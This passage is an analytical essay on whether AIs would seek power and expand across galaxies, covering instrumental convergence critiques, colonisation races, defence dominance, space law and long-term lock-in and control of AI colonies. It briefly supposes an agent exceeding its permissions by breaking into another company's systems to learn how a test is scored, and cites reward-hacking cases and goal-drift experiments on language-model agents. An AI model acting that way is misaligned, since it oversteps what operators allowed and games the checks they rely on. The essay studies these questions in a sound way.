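The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that certain means would help agents with many different goals with the claim that many agents would actually pursue those means. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for AI catastrophe depends on a much stronger claim than either of these, that many AIs would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without trying to wipe out every competitor.

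Thorstad also objects to the theorems themselves. Turner and colleagues' result is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which is not the same as seizing power. He thinks models of this kind describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. The models also leave out the people who would design the agents, and some of the dangers they describe may have easy technical fixes.

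He is right that a thing's usefulness doesn't show how far an agent would go to get it. But his bank example is less persuasive for distant galaxies. Robbing a bank harms somebody, but an AI with ordinary scruples could take a lifeless galaxy without wronging anyone. (Whether an AI would leave Earth alone is a different matter.) People also limit their pursuit of wealth because it takes time and effort they would rather spend on other things. Few devote their lives to getting rich, but many would accept a fortune if it took six hours to collect.

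The disagreement is then about what goals AIs will have. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that training will sometimes produce goals that nobody intended. But an AI that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned without threatening anyone. The danger comes from an AI that gives human interests far too little weight, and he sees no good argument that training will go that wrong. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

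This is good evidence that a language model can recognise a terrible plan. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do if a forbidden action were the easiest way to finish a task, because knowing a rule is different from being motivated to follow it. Thorstad accepts that difference, and says that people who expect AIs to lack moral motivation have to argue for that view. People who expect AIs to have moral motivation also have to argue for theirs.

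### If an AI's goals were random

Gallow (2024) asks in *Instrumental Divergence* what a rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random. According to Thorstad's summary, such an agent would tend to keep its options open, keep its present desires, and leave less of the future to chance. Gathering resources is not on this list. A random desire is as likely to be for fewer paperclips as for more, and some agents would want the galaxies to stay as they are.

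Thorstad complains that power-seeking theorems ignore designers. The best reply is that people will not pick goals at random. They build AI systems to cure diseases, make products and earn money, all of which take resources, so including designers may strengthen the case for resource-seeking. But it also makes limits more likely, since a company that orders a million cars doesn't want every available resource turned into cars.

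Two of the remaining tendencies could also lead an AI to expand into space. A tendency to keep more options open might favour acquiring more galaxies, and a tendency to leave less to chance might favour building backups and defences. But probes that drift out of control would add uncertainty, and a tendency that holds only slightly more often than not can't support a confident forecast.

Gallow's result that a rational agent would tend to keep its desires is also in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI could abandon its galactic project halfway without being irrational. That possibility matters more for a plan that takes billions of years than for one that takes a week. But their argument does not make abandonment likely, because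 an AI can still see that keeping its goal is the best way to achieve it.

### Cooperation and diminishing returns

Vallstrom (2026) argues in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* that advanced AIs would have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies, and that this may be why astronomers see no sign of anyone doing so.

Part of his case is that evolution often favours cooperation. Hunters who share food, for example, survive runs of bad luck that kill hunters who don't. He expects the same pressure on any AIs that reproduce, vary and compete. He also expects cooperation to grow with wealth, since the wealthy lose little by giving away things they hardly need.

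By his definition, extra resources have diminishing returns if their value eventually grows no faster than the square root, the cube root or any higher root of the resources. The logarithm meets this condition, and studies have found that people's well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of their income. The benefit of extra safeguards also levels off. If each one works independently 90% of the time, two give 99% protection and three give 99.9%. In general, if n independent safeguards each work with probability p, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

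Expanding can be worthwhile even if each extra star adds less value than the last, because launching takes so little energy. Suppose the value of n stars is the natural logarithm of n. Going from one star to 7.6 × 10¹⁹ stars adds about 46 units of value, while using six hours of one star's output gives up 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ units. Launching would be worthwhile if the plan had better than about 3 chances in a million billion of working. It is also unclear why an AI's goals should level off as human comfort does. An AI that aimed to calculate digits of pi, for example, could always use more resources to calculate more of them.

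Vallstrom says that a cooperative society would need a good reason to do something with as much impact as taking over a galaxy. If an AI has little to gain from more stars, even a mild reluctance to disturb them may well be enough to keep it from expanding.

That reluctance is the least certain part. A singleton would have no rivals or partners, so evolution might not push it towards cooperation. If many AIs compete, selection might favour the ones that spread, whatever their goals. The evidence about people is also mixed. Vallstrom cites findings that wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did, but also that people give away a smaller share as the sum grows, and that in some experiments they lie more readily when they have more to gain.

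### What present systems can show

Researchers can test these ideas on today's AI systems only on a small scale. Suppose an agent taking a cybersecurity test goes beyond what its operators allowed and breaks into an outside company's systems to try to find out how the test is scored. The agent treats access as a means to a narrow task, much as Omohundro's chess robot would, rather than as a final goal someone gave it.

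In such a break-in, the agent goes after something within reach that seems useful for its current test. This wouldn't show that it wanted resources in general, or that it would continue after getting a good score. An AI would settle other galaxies only if it had a goal that remained unfinished for millions of years and could plan that far ahead.

Some real failures involve AI systems that do less than their designers wanted. Thorstad describes an agent whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Omohundro warned of the same problem in his chess robot. If its goal is to raise the number stored in its win counter, it can change the number directly, which doesn't require a chessboard.

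## Would competition drive AIs outward, and who would hold the stars?

Even if most AIs had no interest in other stars, a few that did could end up with nearly all of them. Suppose 1,000 AIs hold one star each, and 999 of them stay there. The remaining one sends out probes and doubles its number of stars with each generation. After ten generations it has 1,024 stars, more than all the others combined. After twenty it has 99.9% of the occupied stars.

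The economist Robin Hanson (2003) argued on a mailing list that unless someone controls the whole universe, evolution will keep favouring whatever preferences leave the most descendants. He was replying to a suggestion that advanced life would naturally lose the desire to spread. His essay *The Great Filter* describes the losers in this competition as colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate.

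The argument works only if AIs differ in how much they expand, if their copies inherit the difference, and if nobody can enforce a limit. A singleton could enforce one, so for Hanson (2008) the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". If they coordinate only locally, as animals do, selection determines who fills space. Vallstrom's point that evolution often rewards cooperation is weaker here because it applies best to neighbours who keep dealing with each other, and a colonist at the edge of settled space can leave its neighbours behind.

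### How a race would shape the settlers

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out how colonists would behave once such a race had gone on for a long time. In his model, "seeds" (probes that can start a colony) land at "oases" such as stars. Each colony grows for a time s and then launches seeds at speed v towards oases a distance x away. The expected number of seeds that survive the trip is

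G = R(s)/(C × A)

where R(s) is what the colony can spend on launches after growing for time s, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number that must set out for one to arrive. Each generation takes s + x/v years, so the frontier advances at an average speed of x/(s + x/v).

The colonists at the very front have the highest average speed that still keeps G at 1 or more. At that speed G is exactly 1, meaning that one seed from each colony survives on average. If two survived, some colonists could launch earlier or aim farther, accept the extra losses, and pull ahead to form a new front. So colonies at the front grow enormously and then lose nearly everything they launch. If each launched a million seeds, 999,999 would be lost on the way.

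The front would also favour very tough seeds. If every light-year is equally dangerous, making a seed twice as tough is like halving its journey, which could raise its chance of survival from one in a trillion to one in a million. Colonists would be willing to use up to a million times as many resources to build the tougher seed.

Most colonies eventually fall behind the front. Hanson predicts that those that kept their ancestors' preferences would try to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. He compares the process to a wildfire, which consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Slower settlers might later use the resources left behind, but a second wave moving at 79% of the speed of the first would cover only about half the volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49).

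Hanson assumes that technology has stopped changing and that whoever lands first keeps the oasis, and he ignores differences in how hard oases are to defend. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that the short journeys in Hanson's model allow many generations of selection, while long-range settlement takes only a few. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of 10 light-years would take about 10,000 generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs two or three in each galaxy. With so few generations, selection has little chance to change the settlers' goals, and the goals of whoever launches first matter much more.

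### Settlers that only want to grow

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried about what unlimited competition would do to minds. Minds running on computers might hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised modules until nobody conscious is left, even though the economy keeps growing. Or conscious beings might survive but never stop working, because play and leisure use resources and no longer help anyone compete. He presented these as possibilities rather than forecasts, and thought that only a singleton could reliably steer evolution away from them.

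The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the problem in a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?* He thinks people often confuse wasteful races with a deeper conflict of values. In a wasteful race, everyone burns resources to get ahead but would prefer to go slower, so they would all gain from agreeing on a limit. Such an agreement doesn't work with agents that enjoy the race. Carlsmith calls these agents "locusts", because they want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which even an AI that wanted paperclips would consider a waste.

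Carlsmith admits that the example is slightly unfair, since he gets to pick the rival from every possible set of values and nobody is planning to build a locust. But he sees a gradual pressure toward values like the locust's, because agents that come to value power or growth for its own sake may do better than agents that value it as a means. Humane agents could also have milder handicaps, such as refusing to lie, having fragile human bodies to protect, or spending time reflecting while their rivals act.

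A world of locusts might still have some value. Locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships and outwit each other, and if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, they would be conscious. Their competition might also produce as much variety as an ecosystem. Carlsmith takes these possibilities seriously but still thinks such a world could be very bad. He would stop locusts from arising or becoming strong, if necessary by limiting reproduction, military power or settlement. He finds this remedy frightening too, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children to stop them overthrowing him. On balance, he thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such restraint.

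### Expanding first and enjoying later

Humane settlers might not need that protection if they can do whatever locusts do. Carlsmith credits this idea, called the strategy-stealing assumption, to the researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values can copy any strategy that works for their rivals, and differ only in how they use what they win. In a race for the galaxies, humane settlers would expand as fast as possible until there was no unclaimed territory left to reach, and only then turn to making happy lives.

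Instructions for carrying out their good intentions would add almost no mass to a probe. Suppose a probe carries an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of designs, maps and software. Instructions for what to do after the expansion might add one gigabyte, or one part in a billion. If data storage makes up a thousandth of the probe's mass, the total mass rises by one part in a trillion. Even if the probe's speed fell in the same proportion, it would be only 0.01 light-years behind a locust after travelling 10 billion light-years, a delay of less than four days near light speed. The instructions could be shorter still if they only told the probe to obey messages sent after it.

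The humane settlers would not have to postpone all their other aims, either, because a colony could turn to them as soon as it was too far behind the front to help with expansion. If it spent 1,000 years on launches around a star with five billion years left, it would give up 0.00002% of the star's remaining life.

This argument depends on the speed difference being tiny. Suppose two civilisations start 10 light-years apart at the same moment, and whoever reaches a star first keeps it. If the slower one travels at a fraction k of the faster one's speed, it gets a sphere with a radius of 10k/(1 − k²) light-years, ignoring the expansion of space.

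| How much slower it is | Radius of the region it reaches first |
|---|---|
| 1 part in 100 | 500 light-years |
| 1 part in a million | 5 million light-years |
| 1 part in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years |

The last radius is about 300 times farther than anything from Earth can ever travel, so a civilisation slowed only by its instructions would get almost half of everything. But if locusts really could go 1% faster by burning galaxies, and humane settlers refused to, the settlers would end up with a small patch of the Milky Way. A 1,000-year head start would keep the settlers ahead for only about 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the galaxy.

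They could also burn galaxies as fuel to travel faster. They would have no reason to burn the farthest galaxies they can reach, since they could go no further. If settlers burned everything out to 90% of their maximum distance, 27% of the galaxies would remain, because the outer tenth of a sphere's radius holds 27% of its volume. That would be a terrible loss, though far from total. Burning galaxies may also be unnecessary, because probes launched directly from one star need no fuel from galaxies along the way, and a probe already at 99% of light speed can gain only another 1%.

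Humane settlers would also need the self-control to stop racing when the time came, which means keeping their original goals through every copy. If attacking took few resources, they could never relax, because a colony that devoted its star to happy lives would be an easy target for a neighbour that kept making weapons. The plan therefore depends on whether settlers can defend a star with few resources.

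### Is a star easier to hold than to take?

Defence dominance means that holding territory requires far fewer resources than taking it. Distance is the main reason to expect it between stars. An attacker 100 light-years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and its weapons need at least another century to arrive. The defender therefore has at least 200 years to make preparations that the attacker cannot see when it launches. The attacker must then wait another century to learn whether the strike worked, and the defender may have rebuilt by then.

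The defender also has its star's entire energy output and the material of its planets nearby, while the attacker has to send everything across interstellar space. A cloud of dust and debris around the system could absorb some of a strike and give warning of more to come. A defender that was losing could destroy or scatter whatever the attacker had come for, which might make even a successful conquest pointless.

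But distance also helps to hide an attack. A laser beam gives no warning, because it arrives with the first light that could reveal it. A missile launched from 100 light-years away at 99% of the speed of light arrives only a year after the flash of its launch. Each kilogram would carry the energy of about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice that of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested.

The most productive structures may be the easiest to hit. A swarm of thin solar collectors can't dodge quickly, and a defender that had to use fewer, tougher ones would lose much of the star's usable energy. New colonies would be weaker still, because a rival might arrive a few years later, before they had built a swarm or any defences. Threatening to destroy the star's resources would not deter an attacker that only wanted the defender gone.

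The number of enemies matters too. Suppose a colony can repel an attack with a fifth of the resources the attacker uses. It could then hold off one neighbour of equal strength with 20% of its output and use the rest for whatever it valued, but it would need all of its output to hold off five that attacked together.

Some threats would make holding territory useless. A comment on Carlsmith's talk raises vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly light speed and destroy all structure. Nobody knows whether a small colony could trigger it, but one that could would be able to destroy everyone else's stars even if it couldn't capture any of them.

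Carlsmith is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that defence would win in space. One commenter on his talk guessed that the chance was perhaps 80%, and inferred that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. That inference understates the danger, because defence dominance would also protect whatever the locusts reached first. If they claimed half the galaxies when defence was dominant and all of them when it wasn't, the expected loss would be 60% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1).

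### Who would get which stars

If defence does win, the first division of the stars could also be the last, the philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. On Earth, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone found a way past them. That source of change would disappear once no major inventions remained to be made. Owners might still trade stars or give them away, but what each ended up with would depend heavily on what they had at the start.

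He considers three ways to make the first division. Under "finders keepers", whoever is most powerful when settlement begins gets nearly everything, and the time to act could be short because the launches need so little energy. An auction would favour whoever is richest at that moment. An agreed allocation could follow some principle of fairness, but the effects of a bad principle might last just as long.

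Agreeing on shares might be easier than the size of the prize suggests. With about 20 billion galaxies in reach, every person alive today could have more than two. Anyone whose wants level off would gain very little from a third. People who care mainly about Earth could give up distant galaxies in return for guarantees about Earth. Agreement would be harder with people or AIs whose goals never level off, since every galaxy that someone else receives is a loss to them.

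An agreement would also have to hold until the settlers arrived. Hanson doubted that anyone could enforce property rights in unoccupied stars against probes moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. A probe that ignored the agreement could settle in a galaxy assigned to someone else, and defence dominance would then make it hard to remove. To prevent this, the parties would have to inspect each other's probes before they left the Solar System.

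### Earth, the Solar System, then other stars

The competition for the stars may be decided before anyone leaves the Solar System. One way to think about it is in three stages. First, someone might win control of Earth with advanced AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, someone might win control of the Solar System by building a swarm of collectors around the Sun. Powers would compete for other stars only if several of them survived both stages.

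The second stage matters because a swarm grows exponentially. A thousandth of a full swarm would catch about two million times as much sunlight as falls on Earth. Its owner could place new collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade its rivals' collectors. It might also use the energy to stop anyone else from launching probes.

The value of a head start depends on how fast the swarm doubles. With Armstrong and Sandberg's cautious figure of five years for turning rock into working collectors, a one-year lead makes a swarm only about 15% larger than its rival. If the machines could double their number every month, the same lead would make it 4,096 times larger.

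But fast growth in space would probably mean fast growth on Earth too. Anyone able to run a self-replicating industry among the asteroids could run one on Earth, so one power might already have won there before the swarm mattered. Powers with the same technology would also be unlikely to let a rival grow for a year without intervening.

A company might try to hide the start of a swarm behind ordinary asteroid mining. That seems hard, because developing the machines could take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme. Even a finished swarm would not automatically give its owner control, since being able to collect sunlight doesn't mean being able to aim it accurately at targets across the Solar System.

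The loser of the second stage might still send a few small probes to other stars, though the winner could overtake them. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe takes 100 years to reach a star 10 light-years away. The winner could use the Sun's power to launch its own probe 89 years later at 99% of light speed and still arrive first.

### What space law says

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, forbids any nation to appropriate outer space or a celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty or "by means of use or occupation". The ban isn't limited to the Solar System, so it formally covers other galaxies too. A country therefore can't gain legal title to a star by reaching it first, and it can't auction a star it doesn't own. Dividing the stars lawfully would require a new agreement.

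The treaty bans *national* appropriation, and a few lawyers have argued that this leaves companies and individuals free to make claims. Most reject that reading, because the treaty also makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to supervise them. An AI working for a company would presumably come under the same rule. The treaty does not address an AI that has escaped everyone's control.

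It also has no rule on who owns material removed from an asteroid or planet. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own what they extract from asteroids, but specifies that this doesn't give the United States sovereignty over them. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have similar laws. At a large enough scale, such extraction could make the ban on appropriation meaningless, because a company that dismantled Mercury might own all its material without ever claiming the planet. The Moon Agreement of 1979 treats the natural resources of the Solar System beyond Earth as the common heritage of mankind, but fewer than twenty countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China do not.

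The Outer Space Treaty does not limit how much sunlight anyone may collect. Countries must act with "due regard" for each other's interests, but nobody has tested whether shading a rival's collectors would break that rule. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not lasers or fast projectiles. A country can also withdraw on one year's notice. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away, so a government that gave notice on the day it launched a probe there would be free of its treaty obligations years before the probe arrived.

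## Could a domain billions of light-years across be controlled?

An AI could try to control distant galaxies by monitoring each colony and sending orders in response, but the expansion of space makes this impossible over most of the territory that fast probes could settle. It could instead build its rules into every probe before launch and rely on the colonies to follow them. Expansion does not limit this method, but it would work only if machines could keep the same goals for billions of years, and apply them correctly, without supervision.

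### How far commands can reach

In his 2022 paper, Olson calculated how many signals a colony could exchange with its home galaxy before cosmic expansion cut them off. He started with the radius of the affectable universe, which he put at 16.6 billion light-years, and subtracted the comoving distance that light could have covered during each journey and message.

Suppose a probe travels at speed v, as a fraction of the speed of light, to a galaxy at a comoving distance R. Light would have covered R/v in that time, so the journey costs R/v. At half the speed of light, for example, a trip of 3 billion light-years costs 6 billion. Each signal between the colony and home then costs R. If the budget allows exactly n signals, sent one after another and starting with the colony's first report, then

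R/v + nR = R_max

Solving for R gives the greatest distance at which n signals are possible:

R_n = v·R_max/(1 + vn)

When n = 0, this is v·R_max, the edge of everything the probes will ever reach. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the share of the final territory that lies within R_n is

(R_n/R_0)³ = 1/(1 + vn)³

If probes travel at half the speed of light, colonies in about 30% of the territory (1/1.5³) can report home. Colonies in the other 70% can never even let home know that the probe arrived. Only 12.5% of the territory (1/2³) allows a colony to report and get an answer, because the answer requires a second signal.

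| Expansion speed | Share that can report home | Share that can also get an answer | Greatest distance for an answer (billion light-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of c | 75% | 58% | 1.4 |
| 26% of c | 50% | 28% | 2.8 |
| 50% of c | 30% | 12.5% | 4.2 |
| 80% of c | 17% | 6% | 5.1 |
| 99% of c | 13% | 4% | 5.5 |

As the probes' speed approaches that of light, the share of reached galaxies that can never report back rises to seven-eighths. Olson compares settling that region to settling the inside of a black hole, because ships can enter it but no news comes out. A ruler who wants to stay in touch with as many galaxies as possible should still expand quickly, because faster probes also enlarge the region in contact. The share in contact falls only because the region out of contact grows proportionally more.

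Nearby galaxies could exchange many more signals. NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group (the Milky Way and the galaxies that gravity binds to it), is about 6 million light-years away. It could exchange about 2,770 one-way signals with the Milky Way, or about 1,385 questions with replies. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, the limit is around 70 signals. Expansion sets no limit inside the Local Group, but a reply from the Andromeda galaxy would arrive 5 million years after the question was sent, which is longer than the human genus has existed.

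All these limits assume constant dark energy. If dark energy faded away completely, a colony could exchange any number of signals with home, though each would still take millions or billions of years.

### Orders without reports

A colony too far away to report back could still receive orders for a time, because an order only has to travel one way. The farthest colonies lie at a distance of v·R_max, so an order must leave home while a signal traveling at the speed of light can still cover that distance. Home has about 12 billion years to send orders to the farthest colonies if the probes travel at half the speed of light, but only about 170 million years if they travel at 99% of it.

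The ruler might order a colony to stop fighting its neighbour without knowing whether the colony existed, and it would never learn whether anyone obeyed. General messages would be more useful. For example, if the ruler discovered a dangerous flaw in its machines, it could broadcast the correction to every galaxy still within range.

MacAskill's essay for Forethought includes such a plan, in which probes would carry an AI and tiny construction robots. These would build an industrial base and an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions. But nobody could force a distant colony to follow them, so control would depend on how the probes were designed. The makers would have to give every probe a lasting disposition to obey and a way to tell real orders from a rival's forgeries.

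### How rule by design would work

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the most detailed case for rule by design in *AGI and Lock-in*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of mental work people do. Lock-in is an event that greatly reduces the number of likely long-run outcomes. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a wide variety of goals almost perfectly, and to build institutions that pursued those goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They don't claim that anyone will want to do this.

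Past rulers could leave only written laws for later generations to interpret, but a ruler with AGI could leave a working mind that understood the laws and could judge cases nobody had foreseen. AI systems could also do all the work of running the institution, so it would not depend on people with aims of their own. If the institution had no serious rivals, its loyal machines could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building terrible weapons, matching its strength, or escaping to unsettled parts of space.

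The stored mind would have to survive without damage. In a comment under the essay, one of its authors estimated how much extra storage that would take. He started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 flipped bits in every 100 billion per day, which gives a single bit only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping. A computer can reduce errors by storing several copies of each bit and resetting them all to the majority value once a day. An error then becomes permanent only if most of the copies flip on the same day. With three copies of each bit, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would pick up about two million errors in a billion years. With five, it would have a 99.99% chance of picking up none.

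Accidents could still destroy a whole storage site, so the proposal adds four more. If each site had a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and the others replaced it within a day, there would be a 99.96% chance that at least one was working at every moment for a billion years. Altogether, the data would take up 25 times as much space. That would be a heavy burden if a civilisation stored everything this way, but a light one for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

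Probes may not have enough power for daily repairs. At the same error rate, storing five copies of each bit would leave one or two bits in every million wrong after a million years without repair. With 25 copies, the chance of even one error in a petabyte would be less than one in a million. After several billion years without repair, though, memory like this would contain only noise, and no feasible number of copies would help. A probe on such a long flight would need a sturdier medium, perhaps the diamond that Armstrong and Sandberg propose.

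MacAskill describes how a dominant power on Earth could use the same methods to make a constitution permanent. It would build an AGI whose goal was to enforce the constitution and give it the means, for example by making every police and military robot loyal to the constitution. It would store copies of this AGI in several places. Later AGIs would learn and change, so the power would reload the original from time to time to check that they still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's machines were loyal to.

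### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could start with temporary power and make it permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably stay in power for 10 years. It uses those years to secure another 20, uses the 20 to prepare for 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

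The doubling makes long survival much more likely. A regime with a 1% chance of falling in every decade has only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 10,000 years. But if the 1% risk applies to each period, and each period is twice as long as the last, starting with a decade, the regime needs to survive only 27 periods to last a billion years, and its chance of doing so is 76%. With a 10% risk per period, the chance is 6%. To have a good chance of lasting forever, the regime would have to keep reducing the risk from one period to the next.

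MacAskill points out that rulers have often tried to entrench themselves, which shows that people would attempt lock-in. This history doesn't show that they would succeed, because death and unreliable successors have always hindered such attempts. He expects AI to remove both obstacles.

In a domain of many galaxies, colonies beyond the reach of signals from home would have to keep themselves stable. If each of 20 billion galaxies had an independent 76% chance of keeping the original regime for a billion years, nearly five billion would lose it.

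### What error correction cannot fix

Error correction protects stored data against random damage, so it can prevent a rebellion that starts with a corrupted file. It can't determine how an AI should apply its goals in a new situation, stop the AI from changing as it learns, or remove a flaw that was in the original.

In an online discussion, *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, one participant claims that a well-designed AI could use error codes to keep its copies almost free of corruption until heat death, the state in which no usable energy differences remain. Another replies that this treats error correction as if it worked by magic at every level of a system. The reply is right that error correction has a limit. A computer can recognise a flipped bit by comparing copies, but it can't answer a new question that way, because no copy contains the correct answer.

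Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and a colonist makes a million copies of her mind just before an election. Even if every word of the constitution is intact, colonies could disagree about whether she now has one vote or a million. They could reload the original AGI and ask it, but it would know nothing about the colony's history. Someone would have to brief it, and that person could influence its verdict. Colonies that described similar cases differently might get different answers from identical copies of the AGI.

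### Drift through learning

An AI can't run a galaxy for a billion years without learning. This may do no harm if its goals are stored in a separate file that learning doesn't change. But people seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that AGI might be similar. In that case, new experience could change the AI's goals even if its memory had no errors.

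Today's AI agents show a small-scale version of the problem. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals over more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). All the agents tended to drift more in long tasks that required them to adapt, and when the environment put pressure on them. They seemed to drift partly because they increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the task.

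More recent agents do better, but they can inherit drift from weaker agents, which matters for a chain of colonies. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents trade shares to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent agents mostly kept to this goal under pressure, but when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted, they often continued in the wrong direction.

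These experiments show that an agent can drift even when its stored files don't change. They don't show how fast an AI would drift over a billion years, because the agents were working through single tasks and a restart would have brought back the original system. The results also support checking each successor against the original, not just against its predecessor. If each generation kept 99.9% of the previous one's goals, less than 0.005% would remain after 10,000 generations, the number needed to cross the Milky Way in hops of 10 light-years. Requiring every generation to match the original to within 0.1% would keep the error from building up, though the check could still miss a change that appeared only in situations it didn't cover.

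An extremely cautious institution could also limit most of its AIs to narrow jobs, let a few develop technology, and forbid all of them to think about ethics or philosophy. An *AGI and Lock-in* co-author mentions this option in a comment and says it seems like a bad idea. Another commenter doubts that anyone could separate technological thinking from philosophical thinking, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He adds that feasibility matters less than how much value would be lost. Locking in a set of values would achieve little if the only way to do it lost 99% of what the universe could be worth.

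### Flaws in every copy

The same commenter describes a civilisation that has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new machine design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AIs accept it because they share the same flaw in reasoning. They then fill their galaxies with these machines, which produce something other than pleasure.

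A majority vote can't catch this kind of mistake. If five independent judges each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a case wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is about one in 100 million. But if the judges are identical copies with the same flaw, the chance is still one in a thousand. The author replies that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many different people and AIs review it. That should help, but minds that differ enough to catch each other's mistakes may also disagree about what the goal means.

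Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, accepts that error correction could keep an AI regime stable and regards that as the danger. Its proposals, which it intends for AIs of roughly human ability, include adding random noise to an AI's network, limiting its lifespan, and restarting it at regular intervals. Restarting seems the least promising if it returns the AI to an earlier version of itself, since the regime MacAskill describes reloads the original AGI to preserve its values. A restart would weaken a lock-in only if someone else was ready to take over during the interruption, and there might be no one else in a galaxy full of copies of the AI.

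### Rebellion by distant colonies

On Earth, a dominant institution could send overwhelming force against an AI that stopped obeying, but it could not do this in a galaxy whose reports never reach it. Even where reports did arrive, reinforcements would take millions of years to get there, and the advantage of defence over attack would protect the rebels from neighbours that stayed loyal.

The number of colonies makes some rebellions very likely. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* calls it a "statistical inevitability" that some star systems will go badly wrong as the cultures of billions of galaxies slowly drift apart. If each of 20 billion galaxies had a one-in-a-million chance of ever rebelling, about 20,000 would rebel. The risk per galaxy would have to be about one in 29 billion for an even chance of no rebellion anywhere.

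Still, 20,000 rebellions would leave the original design in charge of 99.9999% of the galaxies. They would be much more serious if one rebel could destroy everyone else, perhaps by triggering vacuum decay, or if the rebels were founding new colonies. When probes hop from one galaxy to the next, a colony whose goals change early can pass its new goals on to every colony farther out in that direction. If home sends probes directly to every galaxy, a rebellion may stay in the galaxy where it starts, provided the neighbours can defend themselves.

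The essay's title refers to a possible remedy, which is to send an enforcer with every probe. An enforcer whose only job was to prevent certain crimes would need to learn less than the colonists, so it would have fewer chances to drift. But if it stayed the same while the colonists kept inventing things, they might eventually find a way around it. The plan looks better if technology reaches its limits before launch, because the enforcer could then carry every possible defence. The enforcer would also need enough force to win on its own, because no help would come.

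None of these failures would necessarily stop the expansion. Olson points out that a civilisation would keep growing as long as each colony found its own reason to settle the next galaxy, even if the reasons changed completely along the way. An AI's descendants might therefore occupy billions of galaxies long after its goals had disappeared.

### What a singleton could mean at this scale

Inside the Local Group, a singleton in Bostrom's sense could still work something like a government. Local enforcers would handle anything urgent, and the centre could correct them a few million years later.

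One central authority could not last across more distant galaxies. Once the expansion of the universe had separated the groups of galaxies, nobody in one group could protect or threaten anyone in another. A civilisation that started as one singleton could therefore end as a separate singleton in each group. Under Bostrom's broad definition, these would still count as one singleton as long as their shared design kept their values the same.

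He also describes a singleton that consists of a moral code. Followers of the code give each other preferential treatment, so outsiders gain by joining. Such a code could help hold nearby galaxies together. It would not work between colonies that have lost contact, because they can neither reward each other nor check who is following the code. Trade has a similar problem even at shorter range. *A nightwatchman on every probe* gives the example of Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda, who each agree to use some of their resources for something the other values. Neither can easily verify that the other is keeping the bargain.

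In a 1998 mailing-list message, Bostrom wrote that the idea of a singleton has more to do with global efficiency than with unity of mind. He gave Hanson's wasteful race for the stars as an example of what a singleton would rule out. Colonies could meet this standard without exchanging messages if every probe carried the same rule against racing and every colony obeyed it. The AI that wrote the rule would control the colonies much as a dead lawmaker controls a country that still follows her laws. It would have shaped what they did, but it could not respond to anything that happened.

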